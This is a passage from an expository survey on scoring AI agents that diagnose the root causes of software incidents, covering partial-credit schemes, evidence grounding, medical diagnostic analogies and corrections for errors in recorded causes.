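Lu and colleagues use two further versions of F1 to score how well an agent reconstructs a cascade. Node F1 compares the set of services in the agent's causal graph with the set in the recorded graph, and edge F1 compares the directed links between services. Suppose the recorded path runs from payment to checkout to the storefront, but the agent reports that checkout slowed payment, which slowed the storefront. Its node F1 is 1 because it named all three services, but its edge F1 is 0 because neither link matches. Across their experiments, Lu and colleagues found the links harder to reconstruct than the list of affected services, even when the agent had correctly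 named the origin.

### Disclosing the number of causes

An agent that may name several causes must decide how many to name. Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026), in *MATERO-RCA*, measured how much this decision matters. Their system, which is not a language model, diagnoses industrial machinery from commands, operating states and sensor readings, but their metrics apply to any method that ranks suspected causes or returns a set of them.

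AnyRoot@1 measures whether the first-ranked suspect is a true cause, and CompleteRoots@3 measures whether the top three suspects include every true cause. Set F1 is the average F1 per event, and ExactSet requires a perfect match. On average over five groups of test data, MATERO-RCA scored 96.0% on AnyRoot@1, 100.0% on CompleteRoots@3, 97.8% on Set F1 and 94.3% on ExactSet. CIRCA, an older method, scored 59.8%, 76.5%, 57.2% and 30.5% in the same order.

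The choice of metric can change which method performs best. On one synthetic dataset, StableRCA ranked a true cause first in 96.7% of events, compared with 83.3% for MATERO-RCA. But MATERO-RCA scored higher on Set F1 (94.9% to 89.4%), which measures how closely the set of causes a method returns matches the true set.

Tao and colleagues also calculated exact-set scores for ranking methods using the true number of causes. If an event had two causes, they took the method's top two suspects as its answer. CIRCA's score rose from 30.5% to 54.1%, so many of its failures came from choosing the wrong number of suspects rather than from ranking them badly. But the score of another method, BARO, fell from 41.0% with its own set sizes to 38.0% with the true ones.

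MATERO-RCA determines the number of causes itself. For each candidate set of up to three causes, it calculates a penalty for the alarms and abnormal behaviour that the set leaves unexplained, then adds 0.25 for every cause in the set. It chooses the set with the lowest total, so it includes an extra cause only if doing so reduces the penalty by more than 0.25. Even so, in seven of its nine exact-set failures, the system found every true cause but added a neighbouring variable. If an event has one true cause, such an answer scores 0 on ExactSet and 0.67 on F1.

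The questions in OpenRCA, the earlier benchmark by Xu and colleagues, include the number of causes. Some of the benchmark's 30-minute windows contain several failures in sequence, so Xu and colleagues put the number of failures in the specifications that a language model used to write the questions. For example, one question states that the system "experienced one failure" between 09:00 and 09:30. Gopal and Krishnan explain in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) that each window has one or two causes, and that an answer with the wrong number of causes scores zero. When there are two causes, the scorer matches the agent's answers to the recorded causes in whichever order gives the highest score.

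Disclosing the number of causes makes the question precise, but engineers who open a ticket do not know how many faults they are looking for. If the question had mentioned three causes, agent Z could have submitted its first three suspects and scored 100% on exact-set accuracy, and agent X would have known to keep looking after it found the expired certificate. OpenRCA scores therefore show how well an agent identifies a known number of causes, but not whether it would have noticed a second cause without being told.

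An agent can find the right number of faults and still attribute anomalies to the wrong one. Gopal and Krishnan tested a pipeline that instructed the model to prefer suspects with the earliest anomalies. In a cascade, a cause should precede its effects, but the first measurements in a window were often already abnormal, possibly because an earlier fault had not fully cleared. Removing the instruction raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 19 out of 78 and reduced the share of predicted start times that fell on the edge of the window from 53% to 15%. These results come from a single run on one deployment, and Gopal and Krishnan did not directly test whether leftover anomalies were responsible.

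### How radiologists score several lesions

Radiologists have a similar scoring problem when a scan contains more than one lesion. In ordinary receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a reader gives each patient a single rating, such as the likelihood that the scan shows cancer. Researchers then vary the cut-off for a positive result and plot sensitivity against the false positive rate. Because this method ignores location, a reader who overlooks a tumour in the left lung but mistakes a healthy spot in the right lung for one still gets credit for calling the patient positive.

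Free-response ROC analysis takes location into account. The reader marks any number of suspicious spots and gives each one a confidence rating. A mark counts as a hit if it lies close enough to a real lesion, and as a false mark otherwise. For each confidence cut-off, researchers plot the share of all lesions that the reader hit against the average number of false marks per image. Lowering the cut-off usually adds both hits and false marks.

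Evaluators could adapt the method to incidents by asking agents to state their confidence in every cause they name. Suppose ten incidents have 20 causes in total. If evaluators count only the causes that an agent names with at least 90% confidence, it finds 10 of the 20 and gives 2 false leads. With a 60% cut-off, it finds 14 and gives 8 false leads, and with a 30% cut-off, it finds 17 and gives 25 false leads. Its recall is therefore 50%, 70% or 85%, with 0.2, 0.8 or 2.5 false leads per incident. A team with time to check one false lead per incident would choose the 60% cut-off.

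This analysis separates Y from Z better than F1 does. If Z was more confident in A, B and C than in the other three components, a higher cut-off would have made its answer perfect. No cut-off would do the same for Y, because Y never named C. A confidence cut-off also lets the list vary in length. Complete coverage within the top three is always calculated from three names, even when an incident has only one cause, so an agent gets no credit for stopping after the first.

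The adaptation works best for independent faults, which resemble separate lesions. The comparison is weaker for cascades, because a false mark on a scan usually points to healthy tissue, while an agent that wrongly blames checkout for the payment slowdown has named a service that is also malfunctioning. An evaluator might want to count false marks on downstream services separately from those on healthy ones. When several conditions were jointly necessary for an incident, the number of "lesions", and therefore the recall on the vertical axis, depends on which conditions the evaluator chose to record.

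The evaluator also has to replace the distance between a mark and a lesion with a rule for matching names, and decide, for example, whether a pod counts as a match for its service. Without such a rule, an agent that names the cart service and three of its pods could get one hit and three false marks for a single suspicion.

### How INTERNIST-1 handled several diseases

Early medical software also had to decide whether a patient had more than one disease. Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, and it covered more than 500 diseases in internal medicine. The program scored each disease by adding points for the patient's findings that the disease explained, and subtracting points for findings it did not explain and for expected findings that were absent.

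The program then treated two highly ranked diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. INTERNIST-1 asked questions to choose between the leading disease and its competitors. Once it reached a conclusion, it set aside the findings that the chosen disease explained and repeated the process on the rest, with a bonus for diseases linked to those it had already diagnosed.

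This approach allowed for any number of diseases, but an early mistake could lead to errors in later steps. If the program wrongly attributed a fever to the first disease, it could no longer use the fever as evidence for the second. An incident agent that works through causes one at a time would face the same risk. For example, it might blame every payment error on the expired certificate and discard the ones that are evidence of the bad routing rule.

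In 1982, Miller, Pople and Myers published a test of INTERNIST-1 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 19 difficult cases with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of the diagnoses, the hospital's clinicians found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in the journal found 35. Pooled over all the cases, recall was 58%, 65% and 81%. Recall is higher when a program finds two of a patient's three diseases than when it finds one, whereas any-hit and exact-set scores are the same in both situations. Recall does not count wrong diagnoses, so an evaluator would need precision as well. Miller and his colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use, partly because it sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause.

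INTERNIST-1's distinction between rival and coexisting diseases is useful for incident agents because a list of causes is ambiguous. Kiro's agent presented its two causes as alternatives when it reported "either a production bug or capacity scaling". Agent Z's list of six components could mean that all six are at fault or that only one is. Precision and exact-set accuracy are based on the first meaning. Coverage within the top k suits the second, at least when there is only one cause to find.

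Evaluators could remove the ambiguity by asking the agent for a separate ranked list of explanations for each fault it diagnoses. For example, it might report that the payment certificate has expired and that, independently, either the search disk or the search index has failed. Evaluators could then measure how many of the actual faults the agent identified, how highly it ranked the correct explanation for each, and how many faults it reported that were not present.

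## Partial credit for incomplete or imprecise diagnoses

Even when an incident has only one cause, an agent can be partly right about it. In the payment example, an agent might report that the service is running out of memory. This is true and names the right service, but it leaves out the release with the unlimited cache, which an engineer needs to roll back. A pass-or-fail score must treat this answer either like the complete diagnosis or like one that blames a healthy database. Many evaluators give partial credit instead, but they disagree about what it should measure.

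### Three ways to grade a near miss

OpenRCA's partial score is the simplest. Gopal and Krishnan give an answer credit for each requested item (component, start time or reason) it gets right, so two out of three earn 67%. They report the average of these fractions alongside the benchmark's all-or-nothing score, which is the only score Wang and colleagues report.

The fraction is easy to calculate, but it gives every item equal weight, even though some are more useful than others. An agent that gets only the start time right earns a third of the credit, although the engineer probably knew from the alert roughly when the trouble began. The credit also depends on which items the question covers. An agent that identifies the component and the time but not the reason scores 67% if the question covers all three, and zero if it covers only the reason.

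Clark and colleagues found that exact matching often failed diagnoses that were in fact correct, so SREGym uses a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- *Localization:* Does the diagnosis name the component where the fault began, distinguish it from components that failed as a result, and avoid blaming a healthy one?
- *Characterization:* Does it identify the mechanism, give concrete details such as the wrong port number, and avoid naming an unrelated type of fault?
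- *Scope:* Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components, include all the involved ones, and describe the impact correctly?

Each group's score is its share of "yes" answers, and the overall score is the average of the three group scores. An answer that scores zero in one group can score at most six ninths overall, which is below the pass mark of seven ninths.

The group scores help developers see what an agent misunderstood. In one SREGym problem, a faulty disk returns intermittent read errors. Across nine runs without added noise, three agents never scored above 0.22 overall and always scored zero for characterization. They blamed the application or its traffic and never considered the hardware. One weakness of the checklist is that three of its questions give credit for avoiding a mistake, so an answer as vague as "something is wrong" could score three ninths.

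incident.io, a company that sells incident-management software, grades its agent's past investigations by their likely consequences. The grader imagines a responder who acted on the headline diagnosis, and compares where that person would have ended up with what actually needed fixing. A diagnosis scores 0% if it points to an unrelated part of the system. It scores 35% if it names the right area but leads to work that would not have resolved the incident, such as reverting the wrong change. It scores 65% if it leads towards the fix but leaves the responder one step to work out, and 100% if it leads straight there. A wrong file name does not lower the grade when the cause is right.

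The table shows illustrative grades for answers about the payment incident under each of the three schemes. In this example, the recorded cause is the unlimited cache in the payment service, and every answer gives the right start time and describes the impact correctly.

| Agent's answer | OpenRCA's fraction | SREGym's checklist | incident.io's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service's certificate has expired | 67% | 67% (fail) | 35% |
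| The payment service is running out of memory | 67% | 67% (fail) or 78% (pass) | 35% or 65% |
| The new payment release has an unlimited cache | 100% | 100% (pass) | 100% |

OpenRCA gives the first two answers the same fraction, although only the second is true. On SREGym's checklist, the memory answer includes neither the mechanism nor its details, and it passes only if the grader decides that running out of memory is not an "incorrect or unrelated" type of fault. On incident.io's scale, the grade depends on whether the grader expects the responder to add memory, which only postpones the next slowdown, or to look at what is filling the memory, which will lead to the cache.

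### Weights as judgments about consequences

The weights can decide which agent looks best. Suppose three agents each investigate the same ten incidents, and an evaluator uses incident.io's scale.

| Agent | Grades | Mean grade | Leads towards the fix (65% or 100%) | Complete (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 at 100%, 5 at 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Q | 3 at 100%, 5 at 65%, 2 at 0% | 62.5% | 80% | 30% |
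| R | 4 at 100%, 6 at 35% | 61% | 40% | 40% |

Q and R have almost the same mean grade, but Q leads responders towards the fix twice as often. R has a higher mean grade than P, even though it leads responders towards the fix less often, because it gets 35% for each of six diagnoses that send them to do the wrong work. P has the lowest mean grade but gives the most complete diagnoses.

Small adjustments to the weights can change the ranking. Raising the grade for "right area, wrong work" from 35% to 40% would increase R's mean to 64%, above Q's. Lowering it to 15% would reduce R's mean to 49%, just below P's.

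A team could choose weights by estimating how much time each kind of diagnosis saves. For example, a complete diagnosis might save an hour, and one with a missing step might save 40 minutes. A diagnosis that names the right area but suggests the wrong work might waste 20 minutes, because it is plausible enough for engineers to try. One that names an unrelated area might waste only 10 minutes, because they soon notice the mistake. Under these assumptions, a diagnosis closer to the truth can do more harm than a completely wrong one. P saves an average of 25 minutes per incident, Q saves 36 and R saves 12.

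*RCA Bench*, from the monitoring software company Edge Delta, uses a scale based on a similar concern. An agent earns 1 for naming the code change that caused the incident and 0 for blaming an unrelated deployment that happened at about the same time, which Edge Delta considers the worst possible answer because it misdirects the response team. An agent that names any other wrong change can earn up to 0.5 if it is right about matters such as the failing service and the remedy. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both have perfect scores on the benchmark, so partial credit no longer affects how they compare.

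Any such weights are predictions about what people will do with a diagnosis, and they can be wrong. In SREGym, agents attempt a repair after submitting their diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that repairs succeeded in 68 to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis, depending on the agent and the amount of noise, but also in 22 to 62% of runs with an incorrect one. Some agents applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. A low grade may therefore overstate the harm of a wrong diagnosis if whoever acts on it keeps checking the result.

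### Medical scales for near misses

Doctors often write a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, so medical researchers have also had to decide how to grade answers that are close but not correct. In 2012, Bond and colleagues published a five-point scale for how close such a list comes to the final diagnosis. As *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* explains, a list gets 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, and 3 if it includes something closely related. Lists further from the correct diagnosis get lower grades.

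This scale gives no extra credit for putting the right disease first. In a 2023 version of the same study, a language model's lists had a median grade of 5, but the correct diagnosis was first in only 29% of them. The scale also does not penalise long lists. Agent Z in the earlier example, which named all six components when three were at fault, would get a 5.

*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* took irrelevant suggestions into account. Three doctors rated each list of suggested conditions as poor, okay, good or excellent. A list could be rated poor for leaving out the most important conditions or for including diseases completely unrelated to the symptoms. This method is closer to how an engineer would experience Z's answer, since every listed component that isn't at fault takes time to check.

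Grades such as 5, 4 and 3 rank answers but do not measure how much worse one is than another in practice. Mistaking one bacterium for another that responds to the same antibiotic may make no difference to the patient, while mistaking bacterial meningitis for viral meningitis can be fatal. A grader might still call both mistakes "very close", and they would then count equally in an average of the grades.

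*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* turns such grades back into a pass or fail. In this 2025 benchmark, Microsoft researchers converted 304 published cases into exercises in which a doctor or a model starts with little information and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. A judge model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct. The threshold makes the accuracy figure easy to understand, but a grade of 3 counts the same as a 1. The researchers report the cost of the tests separately, so readers can decide how much extra accuracy is worth.

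### Scores based on shared words

Some researchers measure how closely the wording of a diagnosis resembles that of the recorded cause, which avoids the need to choose weights. BLEU, for example, counts short runs of words that the two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of their words, so it can also give credit for synonyms.

Text-similarity scores such as BERTScore can be high for wrong diagnoses. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian for *CloudIR-Bench*. They removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked eight language models to infer it from the rest. On every company's reports, each model's top-ranked answers averaged a BERTScore between 77 and 82 out of 100. But annotators who read 375 predicted causes from three of the stronger models judged only 26.4% correct.

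The two figures are consistent, because a BERTScore of 80 means that the texts are similar, not that 80% of the answers are right. Two descriptions of the same outage will usually be similar even if they disagree about its cause.

In July 2022, for example, a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, stopped Google customers from attaching files to support cases. A model's diagnosis was instead a failure in the upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". Tran and colleagues point out that descriptions of causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary given to the model already described A, so the model could repeat A, get B wrong and still score well. Similarly, a score based on shared words can be high even when a diagnosis contradicts the correct one,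 because "the new release caused the slowdown" and "the new release did not cause the slowdown" use almost the same words.

Even the annotators' accuracy figure of 26.4% depends on giving credit to incomplete answers. Of the 99 predictions they accepted, 90 were missing details and only 7 matched the recorded cause precisely. An evaluator who accepted only precise answers would have reported an accuracy of about 2%. Annotators could have graded the imprecise answers by asking whether an engineer could have fixed the problem without the missing details.

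### Right answers with inadequate support

An agent can also name the right cause without evidence linking it to the failure, so its diagnosis is correct but not grounded. For example, OpenRCA 2.0 tests for grounding by requiring a verified causal path, while Cloud-OpsBench checks which facts the agent retrieved.

Cloud-OpsBench contains 754 injected faults of 57 types in two test applications, a shop called OnlineBoutique and a booking system called TrainTicket. After confirming each fault, the researchers saved the system's responses to a wide range of diagnostic queries. Every agent therefore investigates the same saved evidence but chooses its own queries. Annotators listed the facts needed to establish the cause, about three per case, and the queries that would reveal each fact. An agent can collect a fact through any of the queries listed for it.

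In one case, OnlineBoutique's currency service received no traffic because it required pods with the label "env=production", which its pods did not have. An agent has complete evidence if it finds that no pods are connected to the service and then compares the label the service requires with the labels on the pods. It can make this comparison with separate queries or by reading one configuration file that contains both. An agent that sees the disconnected service and the required label, but never checks the pods, scores 75% for evidence coverage but fails evidence closure, a stricter measure that requires a complete set of facts.

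GPT-5 named the correct component and fault type in 68% of cases on each application, but in 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, it did so without complete evidence. These cases make up nearly half of its correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique and more than 40% on TrainTicket.

The annotators might have overlooked other valid ways to establish a cause. To check, the researchers audited 100 diagnoses by GPT-5 and two other models that were correct but had incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to the underlying setting or resource. In another 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent guessed. Only 5 relied on valid indirect evidence that the annotators had missed.

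The 73 cases are harder to judge than the label suggests, because stopping at a revealing message is sometimes reasonable. In one TrainTicket case, an agent saw that a service's connection to its database on port 34001 was refused. It correctly blamed the port but never checked which port the database was using, which was 3306. Many engineers would also suspect the port, although the connection could also be refused if the database had stopped.

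In an OnlineBoutique case, the agent had less evidence for its diagnosis. It saw a service's response time rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and reported an artificial delay in the code without reading it. The benchmark gives agents a list of permitted fault types, which makes this kind of guess easier. Both agents fail on evidence closure, but the first needed one more check, while the second had shown only that the service was slow.

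### When the evidence is there but the reasoning fails

Agents can also collect the necessary evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 did this in only 3.9% of cases, but Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did so in 21.7%. An agent that fails this way probably needs better reasoning more than better access to data.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) classifies how this reasoning goes wrong. The study ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six openly available models and used GPT-5 to label failures in 3,073 of the resulting reasoning records. It lists 16 types of failure in three groups. Procedural failures disrupt the investigation, for example when an agent repeats the same steps without making progress. Failures specific to root cause analysis include blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that produced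 it. General failures include inventing evidence and placing an effect before its cause.

Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, selecting evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. When any of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. The failures may not have caused the wrong answers, since a difficult incident could make both more likely. The models were far weaker than the best ones now available, so each failure may now be more or less common.

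Surprisingly, runs that contained a poorly supported hypothesis were more likely to include the right cause. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their task's requirement of three hypotheses per incident, even if the agent was confident in only one. They counted a run as correct if any hypothesis was right and as poorly supported if any hypothesis lacked evidence, so a run with one sound diagnosis and two weak ones added to fill the list counted as both. To avoid this, evaluators need to grade the evidence for each hypothesis separately.

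### Whether evidence deserves its own score

The main argument for scoring evidence separately is that an engineer who receives a diagnosis does not yet know whether it is right. Cloud-OpsBench's published figures imply that GPT-5 was right in about 90% of the OnlineBoutique cases in which it had complete evidence, and in about 54% of the rest. On TrainTicket, the figures are about 96% and 49%. An engineer who could tell these cases apart would know which diagnoses needed more checking.

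During a real incident, the engineer can't make exactly this distinction. Annotators listed the necessary facts after they knew the cause, so an agent that collects those facts is more likely to name that cause. The engineer sees only the evidence for the cause the agent proposes, which may look convincing even when the cause is wrong.

Engineers also need evidence to make the repair. Cloud-OpsBench argues that they must verify the faulty setting or resource before they change it. For example, an agent that correctly reports a label mismatch but never looks at the pods has not found out which label to use.

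Similar gaps appear in other fields. Kwok and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model, reached a working solution through a chaotic or unverified process. In medicine, *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of them but met every requirement in only 29.4%. It asked the patient 89.9% of the required questions but carried out only 44.1% of the required tool use, so missing clinical actions explain more of the gap than missing questions.

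One reply is that operators need only the answer. If rolling back a release ends an outage, customers do not care whether the agent inspected the cache first. Experienced engineers also act on familiar patterns before they have proof. Collecting more evidence also costs more. With the same model, GLM-5.1, the Codex harness reached evidence closure in 83% of OnlineBoutique cases, compared with 68% for a simple tool-using loop. But it used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), and its accuracy was only five percentage points higher, at 86% compared with 81%.

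This reply is convincing when the proposed action is quick, safe and easy to reverse, because trying the fix is a good test of the diagnosis. It is much weaker when the action is to delete data or move all traffic to another region. It also assumes that the answer is correct, which the operator has to find out.

Evaluators who score evidence have to make sure they are not rewarding presentation. In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that keeps a structured record of its evidence, rival hypotheses and unresolved conflicts, and can leave a case open. On 66 real incidents, it scored 57.7 for its answers and 50.5 for its process, compared with 51.0 and 44.0 for a version without this record. Two older agents scored about 43 and 44 for their answers but less than 10 for their process. They do not produce the same kind of record, so their low process scores may partly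 reflect the format of their reports. Checking which facts an agent retrieved, as Cloud-OpsBench does, is less vulnerable to this problem.

Keeping the two scores separate also avoids having to choose another arbitrary weight. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 had 68% accuracy and 39% evidence closure, which average 53.5%. An agent that was right in 53.5% of cases, always with complete evidence, would have the same average. A team that can safely test each suggested fix might prefer GPT-5, while a team whose repairs are hard to undo might prefer the other agent.

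## Errors in the recorded cause

Partial credit and evidence checks refine the comparison between a diagnosis and the recorded cause, but they still assume that the record is right. Suppose a post-incident review blames a deployment for an outage that an expired certificate caused. An agent that names the certificate scores zero, and an agent that repeats the reviewers' mistake gets full marks. Such cases do not simply cancel out across a large test set. Wrong records can make an agent look much worse than it is, or much better, depending on whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewers. (A grader can also misjudge whether a diagnosis matches the record, but that is a separate source of error.)

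### Independent errors

The company in the earlier example had 1,000 incidents, 300 of them caused by deployments, and an agent with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. An evaluator can't observe the true causes, so they have to measure these figures against the company's post-incident reviews. Suppose the reviews have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. They correctly record a deployment as the cause of 240 of the 300 incidents and wrongly record one as the cause of 35 of the other 700, so they attribute 275 incidents to deployments.

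Suppose also that the agent's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, meaning that among incidents with the same true answer, the agent is no more likely to be wrong where the reviewers were wrong. The agent then answers yes for 90% of the 240 incidents (216) and 10% of the 35 (3.5 on average), which gives the first cell of the table.

| | Reviews blame a deployment | Reviews blame something else | Total |
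|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers yes | 219.5 | 120.5 | 340 |
| Agent answers no | 55.5 | 604.5 | 660 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

The agent appears to have a sensitivity of 79.8% (219.5 / 275) and a specificity of 83.4% (604.5 / 725) when measured against the reviews. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives the general formulas. Let p be the share of incidents that deployments caused, SeA and SpA the agent's sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR those of the reviews.

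Apparent sensitivity = [p × SeA × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpA) × (1 − SpR)] / [p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR)]

Apparent specificity = [p × (1 − SeA) × (1 − SeR) + (1 − p) × SpA × SpR] / [p × (1 − SeR) + (1 − p) × SpR]

If the errors are independent and the agent does better than chance, neither the apparent sensitivity nor the apparent specificity can exceed its true value. The reviewers' false alarms lower the apparent sensitivity, because evaluators calculate it only over the incidents that the reviews attribute to deployments. Those incidents include the 35 false alarms but not the 60 deployments that the reviewers missed. The missed deployments lower the apparent specificity instead.

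False alarms matter most when the cause is rare. If deployments had caused only 50 of the 1,000 incidents, more than half of the incidents that the reviews attributed to deployments would have had another cause, and the same agent would appear to have a sensitivity of 47%.

Errors of this kind have led medical researchers to reject good tests. Doctors in north-east Thailand diagnose melioidosis, a bacterial infection, by growing the bacterium from a patient's samples. When judged against culture, a blood test called ELISA had a specificity of only 73.1%, so researchers discarded it. In *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (2013), Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 patients without assuming that culture finds every case. They estimated that culture detects only about 62% of infections and that ELISA's specificity is about 95%. Many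 of ELISA's apparent false positives were probably infected patients whom culture had missed.

The arithmetic is simpler when the agent has to name one component from a long list, because if the agent and the record err independently, they will rarely name the same wrong component. If the agent is right 80% of the time and the records are right 90% of the time, the agent will appear to be right about 72% of the time. A perfect agent would score 90% against the same records.

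### Shared errors

Now suppose the agent's errors overlap with the reviewers' as much as possible. Among the 300 deployment-caused incidents, the agent misses 30, all of which are among the 60 that the reviewers missed. Among the other 700, the agent repeats all 35 of the reviewers' false alarms and makes 35 more.

| | Reviews blame a deployment | Reviews blame something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
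| Agent answers yes | 275 | 65 | 340 |
| Agent answers no | 0 | 660 | 660 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

The agent's apparent sensitivity is now 100% and its apparent specificity 91.0%, although its true accuracy has not changed. A perfect agent would have a lower apparent sensitivity (87.3%) and would agree with the reviews less often overall (90.5%, compared with 93.5%), because it would contradict them wherever they were wrong. A team that chose between the two agents on these scores would pick the less accurate one.

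Subtil and colleagues describe such overlap with covariances. Let c1 be the share of deployment-caused incidents in which both the agent and the reviews identify a deployment as the cause, minus the share expected if their errors were independent (SeA × SeR). Let c0 be the corresponding difference for the other incidents. The overlap raises the apparent sensitivity by (p × c1 + (1 − p) × c0) divided by the share of incidents that the reviews attribute to deployments. It raises the apparent specificity by the same numerator divided by the remaining share. Here c1 is 0.08 and c0 is 0.045, which adds about 20 percentage points to the apparent sensitivity and just under 8 to the apparent specificity.

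Complete overlap is an extreme case, but some overlap is likely because reviewers and agents often rely on the same evidence. Suppose a dashboard lists every deployment as several minutes earlier than it happened. A release that went out shortly after an outage began will then seem to have come before it. Reviewers who consult the dashboard blame the release, and so does an agent that queries the same deployment times. Missing data can have a similar effect, since an event that was never logged is missing from the evidence available to both.

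This problem could affect some evaluations. The labels for the industrial dataset in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) come from on-call engineers' feedback combined with raw logs. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, tests its agent on incidents labelled by human responders and gives it an archived snapshot of the signals available at the time. Both approaches are reasonable, but if the signals misled the people who responded to an incident, they may mislead the agent in the same way.

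### Correction with known error rates

If an evaluator knows the reviews' error rates and can assume independence, the formulas also work in reverse. The true share of deployment-caused incidents is the share that the reviews report, minus their false-alarm rate, divided by SeR + SpR − 1. In the first table, this is (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 0.30. The agent's sensitivity follows from the same table:

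SeA = [share where both say yes − (1 − SpR) × share where the agent says yes] / [p × (SeR + SpR − 1)]

This gives (0.2195 − 0.05 × 0.34) / (0.30 × 0.75), which is 90%, the true figure.

However, the formula gives a sensitivity of 115% for the second table, which is impossible and shows that the errors were not independent. With a quarter as much excess agreement, the correction would give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%, which are also too high but look believable.

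A company could estimate its reviewers' error rates by investigating a random sample of incidents much more thoroughly and comparing the results with the original reviews. Rates from another company might not apply, since its reviewers may have better tools or more time. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found seven correction methods in the medical literature, including one that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure. Bounds seem more suitable for incidents because any estimate of the reviewers' accuracy will be rough.

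### Panels and composite standards

Another approach is to improve the reference standard, for example by having a panel of engineers judge each incident. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, panel members may decide separately and vote, discuss only the cases they disagree on, or discuss every case until they agree. The review warns that experts often disagree and that strong personalities can dominate a discussion, so an index test's measured accuracy can depend on how the panel worked. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, therefore recommend that studies report specific details of the panel's procedure.

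A composite standard replaces discussion with a fixed rule for combining several imperfect tests. For example, a company could combine its reviews with a replay test, in which engineers send copied traffic to the old and new releases and check whether only the new one fails. The company could then record a deployment as the cause only when both methods indicate it (an "and" rule) or when at least one does (an "or" rule).

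The table shows how the agent would score against each standard if every reviewer and the replay test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and all errors were independent.

| Reference standard | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Agent's apparent sensitivity | Agent's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 80% | 95% | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 89.6% | 99.3% | 88.5% | 86.6% |
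| Review and replay both blame a deployment | 64% | 99.8% | 89.3% | 79.3% |
| Either review or replay blames a deployment | 96% | 90.3% | 74.7% | 88.5% |

The majority vote improves the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. The "and" rule makes the agent's estimated sensitivity nearly right because it removes almost all false alarms from the reference, but it makes the specificity estimate less accurate because it misses more deployments. The "or" rule does the opposite. An evaluator could estimate sensitivity with the "and" rule and specificity with the "or" rule.

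These gains depend on the reviewers' judgments being independent. If three reviewers all trust the same faulty dashboard, their unanimous verdict is no better than one reviewer's. Adding the replay test is more useful than adding a third reviewer because the test can be right when the dashboard is wrong.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

It takes less work to re-examine only the incidents where the agent and the record disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts generally advise against it because it gives biased results. Developers still have good reason to do it, since they want to know why their agent failed, and they will sometimes find that the recorded cause was wrong.

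The bias arises because only disagreements are re-examined, so agreements that are wrong go uncorrected. Suppose the second investigation is always correct. If the agent's and the reviewers' errors are independent, it corrects most of the mistakes in the records, and the agent appears to have a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 90.5%. These figures are slightly too high but much closer to the true values than the original ones. If the errors coincide as far as possible, the agent and the reviewers agree on 935 incidents, and the second investigation never examines the 65 of these that both got wrong. The apparent sensitivity stays at 100%, and the apparent specificity rises from 91.0% to 95.0%, which is further from the true value.

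Subtil and colleagues add that discrepant analysis uses the index test to construct the reference standard, since the agent's answers determine which records are rechecked. They still expect it to be the best available method in some situations, and the independent case above may be one of them. But the evaluator cannot tell from the disagreements alone which case applies.

The evaluator could also re-examine a random sample of the agreements. A sample of 200 of the 935 would contain about 14 shared mistakes, enough to estimate how many remain among the rest.

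### Latent class models

Latent class models treat the true cause of every incident as unknown. They estimate the error rates of all the tests, including the reference standard, from how often the tests agree and disagree, so they do not require any test to be perfect.

Hui and Walter proposed the first such model in 1980, for two tests applied in two populations. For incidents, the tests might be the agent and the reviews, and the populations might be teams that deploy daily and teams that deploy monthly. If pg is the share of incidents that deployments caused in population g, the model predicts how often each pair of answers will occur:

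- Both say yes: pg × Se1 × Se2 + (1 − pg) × (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2)
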